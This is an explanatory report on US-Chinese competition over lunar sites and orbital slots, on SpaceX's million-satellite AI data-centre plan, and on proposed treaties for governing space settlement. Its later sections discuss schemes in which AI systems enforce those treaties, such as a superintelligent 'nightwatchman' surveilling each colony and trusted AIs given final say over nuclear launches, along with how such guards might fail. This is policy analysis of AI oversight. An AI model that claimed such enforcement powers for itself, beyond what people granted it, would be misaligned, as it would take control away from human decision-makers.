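American and Chinese planners both favour the Moon's south pole, where sunlit ridges are close to dark craters that probably contain ice. Their lists of possible landing sites overlap.

NASA aims to land astronauts on the Moon by the end of 2028. In February 2026, it set aside its plan for a space station orbiting the Moon and decided to build a base on the surface. It also turned its next mission, Artemis III, into a crewed test in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that the test was about three months late by September. In the best case, it will fly in summer 2027, which would leave two chances to land in 2028.

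NASA will not choose between the two landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged a range of challenges when he updated the plan in October, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026).

China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030. The mission needs two Long March 10 rockets, one for the lander and one for a crew of three, according to Fan and Li's *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026). China next plans to hold joint exercises at the launch site with a related rocket and the new crew spacecraft, then test-fly the Long March 10, according to People's Daily's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026).

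The landings look mainly like a race for prestige. The American deadline falls just before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) compares NASA's haste with the 1960s. But both countries are taking extra time for safety. NASA added a test flight before its first landing, and David (2026), in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*, quotes a senior Chinese designer who wants every crewed mission flown first without a crew. Rivals who thought a few months would decide everything would be tempted to skip such steps.

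Plans for nuclear reactors on the Moon come closer to a race for claims. A lunar night lasts about two weeks, so a base without a reactor needs either very large batteries or a site on one of the few ridges with nearly constant sunlight. In 2025, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered the agency to prepare a 100-kilowatt reactor for launch by about 2030. China and Russia agreed the same year to build a reactor for their joint base by the mid-2030s.

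Duffy's order warned that the first country to install a reactor could declare a "keep-out zone" and obstruct American plans. In 2023, Bill Nelson, one of his predecessors, said that China might occupy part of the Moon under the guise of research and tell others to stay away. Ye Peijian, a leading scientist in China's lunar programme, has compared the Moon to islands that China disputes with its neighbours. He warned that if others got to the Moon first, China might be unable to go.

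These statements show that officials on both sides fear exclusion. They are weaker evidence that either government plans to exclude anyone, since officials seeking money for a programme have good reason to stress what a rival might do. Even so, the fear alone could cause a race. The United States regards its own safety zones as lawful precautions but worries that a Chinese zone would be a claim to territory, and China could easily see American zones as claims too.

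A reactor zone could matter locally. Designers might place a reactor about a kilometre from the crew to protect them from radiation. A circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres, three times the total area of the Moon's best-lit ground, but that ground is scattered over several ridges, so one zone could take only part of it.

Arriving first would not produce a lead that keeps growing. A base that depends on rockets from Earth expands only as fast as someone pays for deliveries. A country that arrived two years later could build on the next ridge and soon have a base of similar size.

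### First come, first served in orbit

Satellite operators compete under clearer rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites use. A government files an operator's planned frequencies and orbits with the ITU. Earlier filings generally have priority, so an operator with a later filing has to coordinate with those that filed earlier and avoid interfering with their signals.

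The ITU also sets deadlines to stop operators from holding a place in the queue forever. An operator must start using at least one satellite within seven years of filing. In the main bands for large constellations, it must then launch 10% of its planned satellites within nine years, half within twelve and all within fourteen, also counted from filing. If it misses a deadline, the ITU reduces the number of satellites it may operate. At the final deadline, the operator keeps only as many places as it has satellites in orbit.

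Priority applies to frequencies and gives nobody ownership of an orbit. But an operator that fills a narrow range of altitudes makes it hard for others to work there safely.

These rules reward operators for filing early and asking for more than they expect to need, because a filing costs far less than a constellation. In the late 1980s, Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, though it had no satellites. Other users of the orbit objected, and Tonga settled for six, some of which it leased to foreign companies. *One million (paper) satellites*, a 2023 article by Falle and colleagues, counted plans for more than a million satellites in six years of ITU filings.

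| Project | Date | Satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's filing | 2021 | 327,320 | Filed with the ITU |
| Two Chinese filings | December 2025 | 193,428 | Filed with the ITU |
| SpaceX's second-generation Starlink | January 2026 | 15,000 | American approval |
| SpaceX's service for ordinary phones | October 2026 | 15,000 | American approval |
| SpaceX's Starmind data centres | November 2026 | up to 1,000,000 | American approval, with part deferred |

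The Chinese filings are the best example of a possible race for claims. A newly created research institute made both filings in the last days of December 2025. To complete the two constellations in fourteen years, China would have to launch about 13,800 satellites a year, but in 2025 it launched only a few hundred of all kinds. The filings may still be a sensible precaution, because they preserve China's place in the queue. The claim will shrink if China doesn't launch the satellites by the deadlines.

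Starlink, by contrast, is mostly an ordinary investment, because SpaceX launches satellites and sells internet access through them. In January, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses American satellites, approved another 7,500 satellites for the company. SatNews' *FCC Grants SpaceX Approval* (2026) reports a separate approval for phone service. A business that launches for profit can still leave later operators with less room, intentionally or not.

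### A million data centres

AI is the direct reason for the largest of these projects. On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan to run AI on up to a million satellites. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX gave the surging demand for AI computing as the reason for the system. FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the decision as American leadership in "the era of super intelligence", as quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

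SpaceX already has about 11,000 satellites in orbit, roughly two-thirds of all those in operation, according to *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026). Starmind alone would have about 60 times as many satellites as are now operating worldwide.

SpaceX called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). If each satellite powered 100 kilowatts of computing, a million satellites would use 100 billion watts, which would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's output. SpaceX also had a commercial reason to describe a grand future, since it sold shares to the public five months after it applied.

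Parts of SpaceX's application to the FCC look like an attempt to reserve space cheaply. The company asked to be exempted from deployment deadlines and from the bond that operators post to guarantee they will build what they promise. It also asked the FCC to decide outside the usual round, in which the agency considers competing applications together.

The FCC requires SpaceX to launch its first satellite by November 2033, 10% of the million by 2035 and half by November 2038. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives November 2040 as the deadline for the whole constellation, though Newsweek reports that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all the satellites. The intervals, counted from the day of approval, match the ITU's.

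For SpaceX's planned satellites, room in orbit is a scarcer resource than radio frequencies. The company was not trying to reserve frequencies, since the satellites would communicate mainly by laser and it asked to use its radio bands without protection from other users' interference. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the application covers altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometres and that the first satellites would fly just below some Canadian ones. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that every other operator would have to manoeuvre around the system, and argued that one country's licensing process should not decide such matters alone.

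Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, is smaller and more experimental. It would fly clusters of satellites carrying Google's AI chips, starting with two prototypes in early 2027. One design has 81 satellites within a kilometre of the cluster's centre. In Google's radiation tests, the chips' memory began to show irregularities only after nearly three times the dose expected over five years.

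Chinese companies launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network in May 2025. Newsweek reports that Chinese state media have since described plans for AI data centres in space within five years and an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

### Would data centres in orbit pay?

The main argument for moving AI into orbit is the sunlight there. A satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in sunlight almost all the time, and no clouds or air weaken the light. Avi Parrack, lead author of a Forethought report on orbital data centres, thinks the idea depends on SpaceX's new Starship rocket lowering launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less. Launching on today's cheapest large rockets costs customers roughly $1,500 a kilogram. Google estimates that orbital data centres would break even at about $200 a kilogram, a price it thinks launch companies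 could reach by the mid-2030s.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of chips on Earth for five years costs about $3,500 in electricity. Suppose a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies. The table shows the launch cost per kilowatt at four launch prices, three of them from Forethought's scenarios.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt | Compared with $3,500 of electricity |
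|---|---|---|
| $50 (optimistic) | $1,000 | $2,500 cheaper |
| $100 (break-even region) | $2,000 | $1,500 cheaper |
| $250 (conservative) | $5,000 | $1,500 dearer |
| $1,500 (today) | $30,000 | $26,500 dearer |

These figures leave out the cost of building the solar panels and the rest of the satellite, which would use up some or all of the savings. But a company might pay extra to operate in orbit if it had to wait years for a grid connection on Earth.

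Parrack thinks cooling chips in space may not be a serious obstacle, even though there is no air to carry heat away. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre, counting both faces and ignoring any heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. Chips using one kilowatt would therefore need less than a square metre of radiator, compared with more than three square metres of solar panels.

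Orbital data centres could be harder to repair than those on Earth. Chips that use a kilowatt cost something like $30,000, so the $1,500 saving at a launch price of $100 a kilogram is only 5% of their price. The saving would disappear if the operator lost an extra 5% of its computing to faults that nobody could fix. Orbital data centres would also be easier to attack with missiles, although Parrack thinks they might protect an AI model's weights from theft better than a building on Earth.

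The timetable is more doubtful than the physics. A reader of Forethought's newsletter called the report far too optimistic and objected that even its slow scenario has Starship flying three times a day in 2031. The reader gave less than a 5% chance that launch prices would fall to $100 a kilogram by 2032, or that Starship would fly daily by then. In November 2026, Starship was still making test flights.

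The full constellation of a million satellites would need many more flights than Forethought's slow scenario. If satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year. If each weighed two tonnes and each rocket carried 100 tonnes, that would take 4,000 launches a year, or about 11 a day. The world made a little over 300 orbital launches in 2025. The million figure is therefore better read as an upper limit that SpaceX wants to keep open than as a forecast.

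Some of the harm would fall on other people. Hugh Lewis, a debris expert at the University of Birmingham, warns that a 1% failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit every year, according to Gulf Times' *A million satellites?* (2026). The article also reports a University College London estimate that a million satellites could raise launch and re-entry emissions to roughly 70–150 times today's level. The FCC replied that the effects of rocket emissions were outside its responsibilities and that the harm from satellites burning up was speculative. Regulators who approve a national champion but set aside shared damage are acting much as the theory of an unowned commons predicts.

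### How much of this is due to AI?

Most of today's competition began before the recent boom in AI. The American space mining law dates from 2015 and the Artemis programme from Trump's first term. By 2019, SpaceX was seeking permission for about 42,000 Starlink satellites, and China filed for a rival network of nearly 13,000 in 2020. Reusable rockets explain the growth of these networks better than AI does, and rivalry between the United States and China best explains the hurry to reach the Moon.

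AI is largely responsible for the jump in planned satellites from tens of thousands to a million, but it is not the only cause. In CNA's *Elon Musk has approval to launch 1 million satellites* (2026), an astronomer attributes the approval to a satellite boom, an AI bubble and the Trump administration's disregard for environmental regulation. If the AI boom collapsed, Starmind might shrink or disappear, but Starlink and the lunar programmes would probably continue.

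AI could have a larger effect by increasing spending on rockets. The larger lunar seed industry that Metzger and colleagues modelled weighed 41 tonnes. Launching it into low Earth orbit would cost about $62 million at today's lowest prices, but $4 million at $100 a kilogram. Delivering it to the Moon would cost several times more in either case. If demand from data centres made Starship cheap, many more governments and companies could afford to start an industry in space, provided someone had designed machines able to run it.

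Today's conduct in space gives some idea of how rivals behave when positions are scarce and rules are weak. They ask for far more than they can use when requests are easy to make, and they suspect one another of planning to shut them out. They also coordinate frequencies, accept deadlines and delay missions for tests. These habits developed while every extra satellite or lunar building had to come from Earth, which limits the advantage a head start can give.

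If an industry in space could expand itself, rivals might feel less need to crowd one another than they do in low orbit, because the solar system has far more sunlight than anyone could use soon. But a small lead could grow into a very large one, which would give them a much stronger reason to hurry than any satellite operator has now. Orbital filings cannot show which effect would be stronger. Heavy spending on factories that could make most of their own parts in space, long before anyone wanted to buy their output, would be much stronger evidence of a coming land grab. No lunar base or satellite constellation now planned would make most of its own parts there.

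## What agreements have been proposed to prevent the race?

Governments still have time to agree on rules before anyone has a self-expanding industry in space. Researchers who expect AI to shorten that time have proposed several agreements, from a temporary ban on launching probes to an AI guard aboard each one. A proposal can work only if rivals will sign it early enough and can tell when someone breaks it. The strongest party also needs a reason to comply, since nobody else may be able to force it to.

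### Waiting before anyone leaves

The simplest agreement would ban sending probes beyond the solar system for a fixed period. Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space governance so that civilisation doesn't commit itself too early to a single path. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever reaches space first will probably make serious moral mistakes, and that superintelligent AI systems should spend a long time studying ethics before anyone expands. A century-long ban would put only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range.

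Rivals could sign such a ban today, because none of them can yet send a probe that would settle anything. Inspectors could also detect preparations for the most important breaches, at least at first. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes, travelling at 80% of light speed, carries about as much energy as humanity now produces in a year and a half. A 10-kilogram probe like Ivliev's would be much easier to hide, because a large power station could supply its energy in half a day, but it would be so slow that rivals would have centuries to overtake it.

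Checking compliance would become much harder once someone had a partial Dyson swarm. A swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect enough energy for a fusion probe in about two and a half milliseconds. Inspectors could no longer rely on spotting an unusual power supply and would have to watch the launchers.

The strongest party might accept a ban readily, because it could go on building around the Sun in the meantime. The ban's main weakness is that this building could widen the gap between rivals. If two rivals started with industries of equal size, and one doubled every year while the other took 10% longer, the faster one would be 3.5 times as large after a 20-year ban and could launch better probes as soon as the ban ended. 80,000 Hours doubts that long delays are always feasible, since companies want profits and governments fear that an adversary will come to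 dominate space. It sees more promise in deciding now how to allocate property and settle disputes later.

### Agreements with an end date

Forethought also suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that a hasty bargain doesn't bind everyone forever. MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar use Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a model. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964, before they had launched a satellite. The American company Comsat managed the network and held about 61% of the votes. The agreements committed members to negotiate permanent terms within a few years. Those terms took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40%.

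The United States gave up formal control of Intelsat after almost a decade, partly for a practical reason: a satellite link to Paris is useless unless someone in France builds a ground station. A leader in advanced AI whose factories could copy themselves would need far less from its partners. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network in 1971. This did little harm to other countries' telephone service, but a great power that stayed out of an agreement on space resources could make the agreement worthless.

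A temporary agreement must also specify what happens if talks on a replacement fail. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so a deadlock would have preserved American control. If a launch ban expired on a set date, everyone would know when the race could begin and would spend the final years preparing for it. A ban that lasted until the parties agreed on a replacement would avoid this rush, but any party that liked the existing terms could then block a change.

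Delay is also risky because rivals may learn who is winning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources before either knows who will dominate. To enforce the agreement, they would grow in repeated rounds, use AI systems that help people make binding commitments, and rely on outside enforcers. Growing in rounds could limit how far a cheater gets ahead before the others notice.

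A summary of the same work, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, mentions safeguards for voiding deals that were clearly mistaken when they were made. Such a clause would protect people from bad deals, but it would also give the eventual winner an excuse to back out. Rivals could reduce this problem by fixing their shares early while leaving open how anyone may use them.

### A slowdown both sides can check

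The most detailed plan for the AI transition is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, published in July 2026. It describes what might happen if governments adopted a set of policies called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this course but does not forecast it. It thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so a deal in 2029 could come too late.

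Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how each government would check the other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow every new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres would help inspectors find older chips. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

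Self-copying factories would leave much less room for error than chips, because a hidden factory, unlike a hidden chip, could make more of itself. If someone hid 1.5% of the world's industry, it would start about six doublings behind the other 98.5%. If it doubled every month while the rest doubled every year, it would catch up in under seven months.

Plan A limits industry. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Under the plan, the two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. An asteroid would be harder to monitor than a zone on Earth, but inspectors could limit a young space industry's growth as long as it had to import its chips.

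China has a clear reason to sign the deal, because it is behind and an enforced tie would be better than losing. The case for the United States signing depends on its leaders recognising that a race could end in disaster for them too. Alexander says the scenario assumes that the United States decides wisely while other countries pursue their own interests. Plan A also relies on deterrence through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which a country that broke the deal would risk losing its data centres. That threat would weaken if the leading country moved its computing into space, beyond its rival's reach.

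Even a successful deal might not last. Alexander points out that Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also let smaller groups train dangerous AI. He therefore thinks the deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

In the scenario, it does so by giving trusted AI systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make ordinary policy. In Bostrom's terms, the two rivals would have come close to creating a singleton by treaty. The AIs would then prevent the strongest party from breaking its promises. The arrangement would depend on whether people had been right to trust those systems. Plan A allows about ten years to find out, with the research done by AIs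 as capable as the best human experts.

### Who would own the galaxies?

*AI 2040*'s epilogue and its supplement on space governance describe how people might divide the universe once superintelligence exists. Alexander says the team took this part out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange. Under the proposal, people would receive tradable tickets to shares of space. One reader in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* estimates each person's share at about a ten-billionth of the space humanity could reach, or roughly one galaxy. Owners could use their galaxies as they liked, subject to rules such as bans on slavery and torture.

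The epilogue concedes that those who were rich at the time of the AI transition could end up with most of the galaxies by buying other people's tickets. The same reader doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. That doubt is reasonable if owners ask a high price, since all the world's physical capital divided among 10 billion galaxies is about $40,000 per galaxy.

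But most people discount the future heavily and might sell a galaxy for $100 if no one could reach it for millions of years. At that price, $1 billion would buy ten million galaxies. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group soon controlled much of the country's industry.

Inequality on this scale would affect more than luxuries. Someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much energy as someone with one, and might live or keep digital minds running a thousand times as long. Expecting such a division could also make the AI transition more dangerous, because people who thought their wealth at that moment would fix their share for ever would have a strong reason to grab as much as possible beforehand. The supplement raises a similar concern about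 dividing space according to bargaining power.

One remedy would be to ban the sale of tickets. The supplement considers a milder version, a waiting period before selling, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium, which would let later generations correct an unfair first division. But rivals would race to claim the unallocated territory, so this would work only if someone could keep them out until it was released.

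A fair division between countries could still leave an autocracy in charge of its share for ever. If countries received galaxies in proportion to their populations, China would get about 17%, or 1.7 billion. Its rulers might use AI to prevent any challenge to their rule for as long as those galaxies had energy. The bans on slavery and torture would rule out some of the worst abuses, although, according to the supplement, it may take advanced AI to work out exactly what they cover.

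Readers of *AI 2040* had a related argument about religion. One thought believers would tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread as people competed to show devotion. Another expected few groups to freeze their beliefs this way, and said that agreeing to tolerate other faiths had worked better than religious war.

Toleration is an encouraging precedent where people can leave or change their minds, but an AI-run autocracy might allow neither. A guaranteed right to emigrate could therefore protect people better than a short list of banned acts. The critics also have to explain what they would offer an autocracy instead, because China's government would have a strong reason to race if a deal gave it nothing.

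### An AI guard on every probe

Rules for other galaxies would have little effect unless someone could enforce them there. The space supplement suggests that every colonising probe might carry a superintelligent AI to stop the new colony from seizing other people's resources. In August 2026, Forethought developed this suggestion into a fuller proposal. The proposal calls the AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and their property and enforce contracts.

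The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would watch for new industry and new AI systems that might challenge it, and it would let a probe leave only if the probe carried another nightwatchman and obeyed limits on wasteful racing. It would also stop anyone from creating suffering on an enormous scale or building something that could destroy other civilisations. People in different star systems could ask it to enforce their contracts, and it might collect taxes for shared projects. Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves.

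Threats of retaliation are already weak between neighbouring stars, and Forethought argues that they would fail completely between galaxies. A party in the Andromeda galaxy could break a contract and still enjoy its benefits for two million years before the other party found out. If physics allows vacuum decay, nobody could punish a colony that set it off, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light.

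In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) gives another reason to have the rules in place before settlement begins. He argues that a catastrophe able to end a galactic civilisation becomes almost inevitable as the number of independent settlements grows. If each of 100 billion settled systems had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing such a catastrophe, there would be about a hundred every century. The argument assumes that such catastrophes are physically possible, which no one knows.

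The same arithmetic makes the nightwatchman's task very hard. If a nightwatchman stood guard at each of 10²¹ stars and they failed independently, each would need a failure rate below one in 10²³ for a 99% chance that none failed. Forethought asks for 100% reliability, and hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software might provide it. It admits that nobody could build such a system today.

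Using the same design everywhere would create a different danger, because one fault could affect every colony. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail together. With ten independent designs, the chance of that is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10%. Many designs are safer if a failed nightwatchman can harm only its own region, but a single design would be better if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

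Forethought also worries about making bad rules permanent. The nightwatchmen could accept changes from a legitimate authority, but rules that were easy to change would also be easier to corrupt. Distance would also slow any reform. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, a vote counted at the centre would take at least 100,000 years, because the most distant ballots would take 50,000 years to arrive and the result would take just as long to travel back.

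Surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility in a star system. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, though people would then lose their protection against cruel local rulers.

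Governments would have to adopt the rule before the first probe left. Forethought might delay departure further, until engineers knew which dangerous technologies were possible. Once a nightwatchman was in place, the strongest party in a colony would have to obey it. At home, however, the strongest party would still decide which probes left. If it secretly launched a fast probe without a guard, that probe could claim every system it reached first.

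### Would markets and elections be enough?

Salib and Goldstein, who also argue for AI property rights, doubt that the far future needs such elaborate designs. Their paper *Liberalism Forever* starts from the assumption that free markets and democratic government may already provide most of the answers. According to Forethought, which interviewed them, they think most of the usual arguments for these institutions would still hold with advanced AI and space settlement, and that several would become stronger. They prefer to improve existing institutions step by step, and they fear that a long period of collective reflection could become illiberal in practice, because someone would have to stop people who wanted to leave.

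They consider inequality a fairly ordinary problem that governments can solve by taxing the rich and giving money to everyone else. They also favour auctioning property over handing out equal shares. These two approaches may differ less than they seem to, because if an auction's proceeds went equally to everyone, the highest bidders would get the galaxies and everyone else would get money, much as they would if people sold their tickets.

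Salib and Goldstein also doubt that anyone could monopolise the Sun's energy, because one company's collectors would not stop others from adding their own. This is true for most of the period of growth. If the collectors doubled in number every year, 99% of the sunlight would still be unclaimed about seven years before they captured all of it. But newcomers would need to reach space, and an established owner might stop them. In the last few years of growth, newcomers would also have to buy a place, fight for one or build closer to the Sun.

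Their argument is weakest before property rights exist. An auction works only if the losing bidders accept the seller's right to sell. The United States has auctioned radio frequencies since 1994, and companies pay for them because the government can penalise anyone who transmits without a licence. No government could sell Mercury on those terms. If the United States auctioned it to American companies, China would have no reason to accept the result.

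Democracy doesn't fill this gap either, because elections make a government answer to its own voters and not to the foreigners it excludes. French men could already vote when France took Tunisia in 1881. Taxes have a similar limit, because a government could tax a company's collectors near Earth but would need a local enforcer, much like a nightwatchman, to tax those in Andromeda.

Property rights might also not survive the AI transition. *On owning galaxies* criticises as unimaginative the idea that people will soon exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. A reply defends the idea as one possible outcome. AI systems might follow their developers' instructions, as they largely do now, in which case nobody would have told them to redistribute everyone's wealth. Companies have little reason to build an AI that would redistribute it.

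Salib and Goldstein themselves see a threat to democracy. Today even a dictator needs officials and soldiers who could turn against him, and loyal AI systems could replace them. Step-by-step reform can deal with many such dangers as long as people can correct their mistakes. This approach is reasonable for an economy within one legal system, including much of what people might build near the Sun, but it offers little help with a probe that nobody can call back.

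### Stopping the first launch

Before anyone launches a probe that nobody could overtake, all these plans need either cooperation among everyone able to launch or one power secure enough to stop the rest. Even the liberal approach requires someone to recognise and defend the first property claims. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests combining cooperation with a single power, with the United States and China jointly building one AI committed to the common good. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a guardian AI for the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence, and reports that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a similar idea in 2022.

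A single country might be able to enforce a ban without superintelligence. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates that orbital interceptors designed to destroy rockets taking off from today's fixed launch sites would cost roughly $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion in total over 20 years of operation. The United States is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence. Milder methods, such as occupying the best orbits and lunar sites, would add only about 5–7% to a rival's costs.

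The United States may soon have most of the rockets it would need to enforce a ban by force. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service. Parrack expects the country to build the means to exclude others but not to use them. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking US interceptors, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites, so enforcement could start a war.

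This possibility gives China a reason to seek a deal soon, because its bargaining position would worsen once the interceptors were in orbit, but it gives the United States less reason to offer one. A country that could stop everyone else's probes could still send its own, so other countries would need inspectors at its launch sites, and a way to stop its launches, before the interceptor system was complete.
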